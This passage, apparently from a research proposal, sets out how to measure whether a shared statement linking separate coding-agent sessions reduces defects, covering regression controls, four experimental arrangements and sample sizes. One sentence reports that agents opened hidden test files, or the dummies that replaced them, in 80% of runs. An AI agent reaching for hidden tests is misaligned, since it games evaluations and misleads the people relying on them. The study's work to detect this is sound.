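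**The controls.** Size is essential. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests and found that apparent differences between agent products largely disappeared once it accounted for the amount of code changed. The study should also control for the strength of the dependency, the model, the time between the sessions, the amount of human review and the difficulty of the tasks. With a separate constant for each repository, the analysis would compare pairs within the same project:

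log-odds of a boundary defect = repository + *a* × dependency + *b* × link + other controls

Here *link* is 1 if the pair has a given kind of link and 0 if not. If *b* were −0.7, a link would be associated with roughly half the odds of a defect. A link should make no difference to pairs whose files have no connection, so an apparent benefit there would suggest that linked sessions differ in some other way, such as having more careful users.

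Logs can't rule out every such difference, because people write more detailed briefs for some jobs than for others. An experiment can rule them out by giving the same pair of requests to agents in four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the agents receive |
|---|---|
| One context | Both requests |
| Two contexts, no link | One request each |
| Two contexts, linked | One request each, and the same statement of the shared decision |
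| Two contexts, unrelated text | One request each, and the same irrelevant text of equal length |

The last arrangement would show whether a longer prompt alone changes the result. All four arrangements would use the same model, tools and total budget. The requests should be a random sample of past changes to connected files, not hand-picked collisions.

Destefanis and Aste found that teams in one arrangement averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in another, with identical instructions and the same model, so the experiment needs several runs of each pair. It also needs to keep the hidden tests out of the agents' reach. When the researchers replaced those tests with dummy files, agents still opened the dummies in 80% of runs.

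The experiment would have to be large. If 10% of unlinked pairs had a boundary defect and a shared statement cut that to 5%, researchers would need about 435 pairs per arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 2% and 1%, they would need about 2,300 per arrangement. Repeated runs of one pair would not fully substitute for more pairs.

Comparing the linked agents with the unlinked agents would show how much the shared statement helps, and comparing the linked agents with the single context would show what loss remains. The single context makes both changes together and may mix them in the same lines, in which case neither could be tested alone. Researchers should therefore identify in advance where the two requests connect and count faults there in every arrangement. If the single context had as many of these faults as the unlinked agents, the cause would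 be the difficulty of the connection rather than the division of the work.
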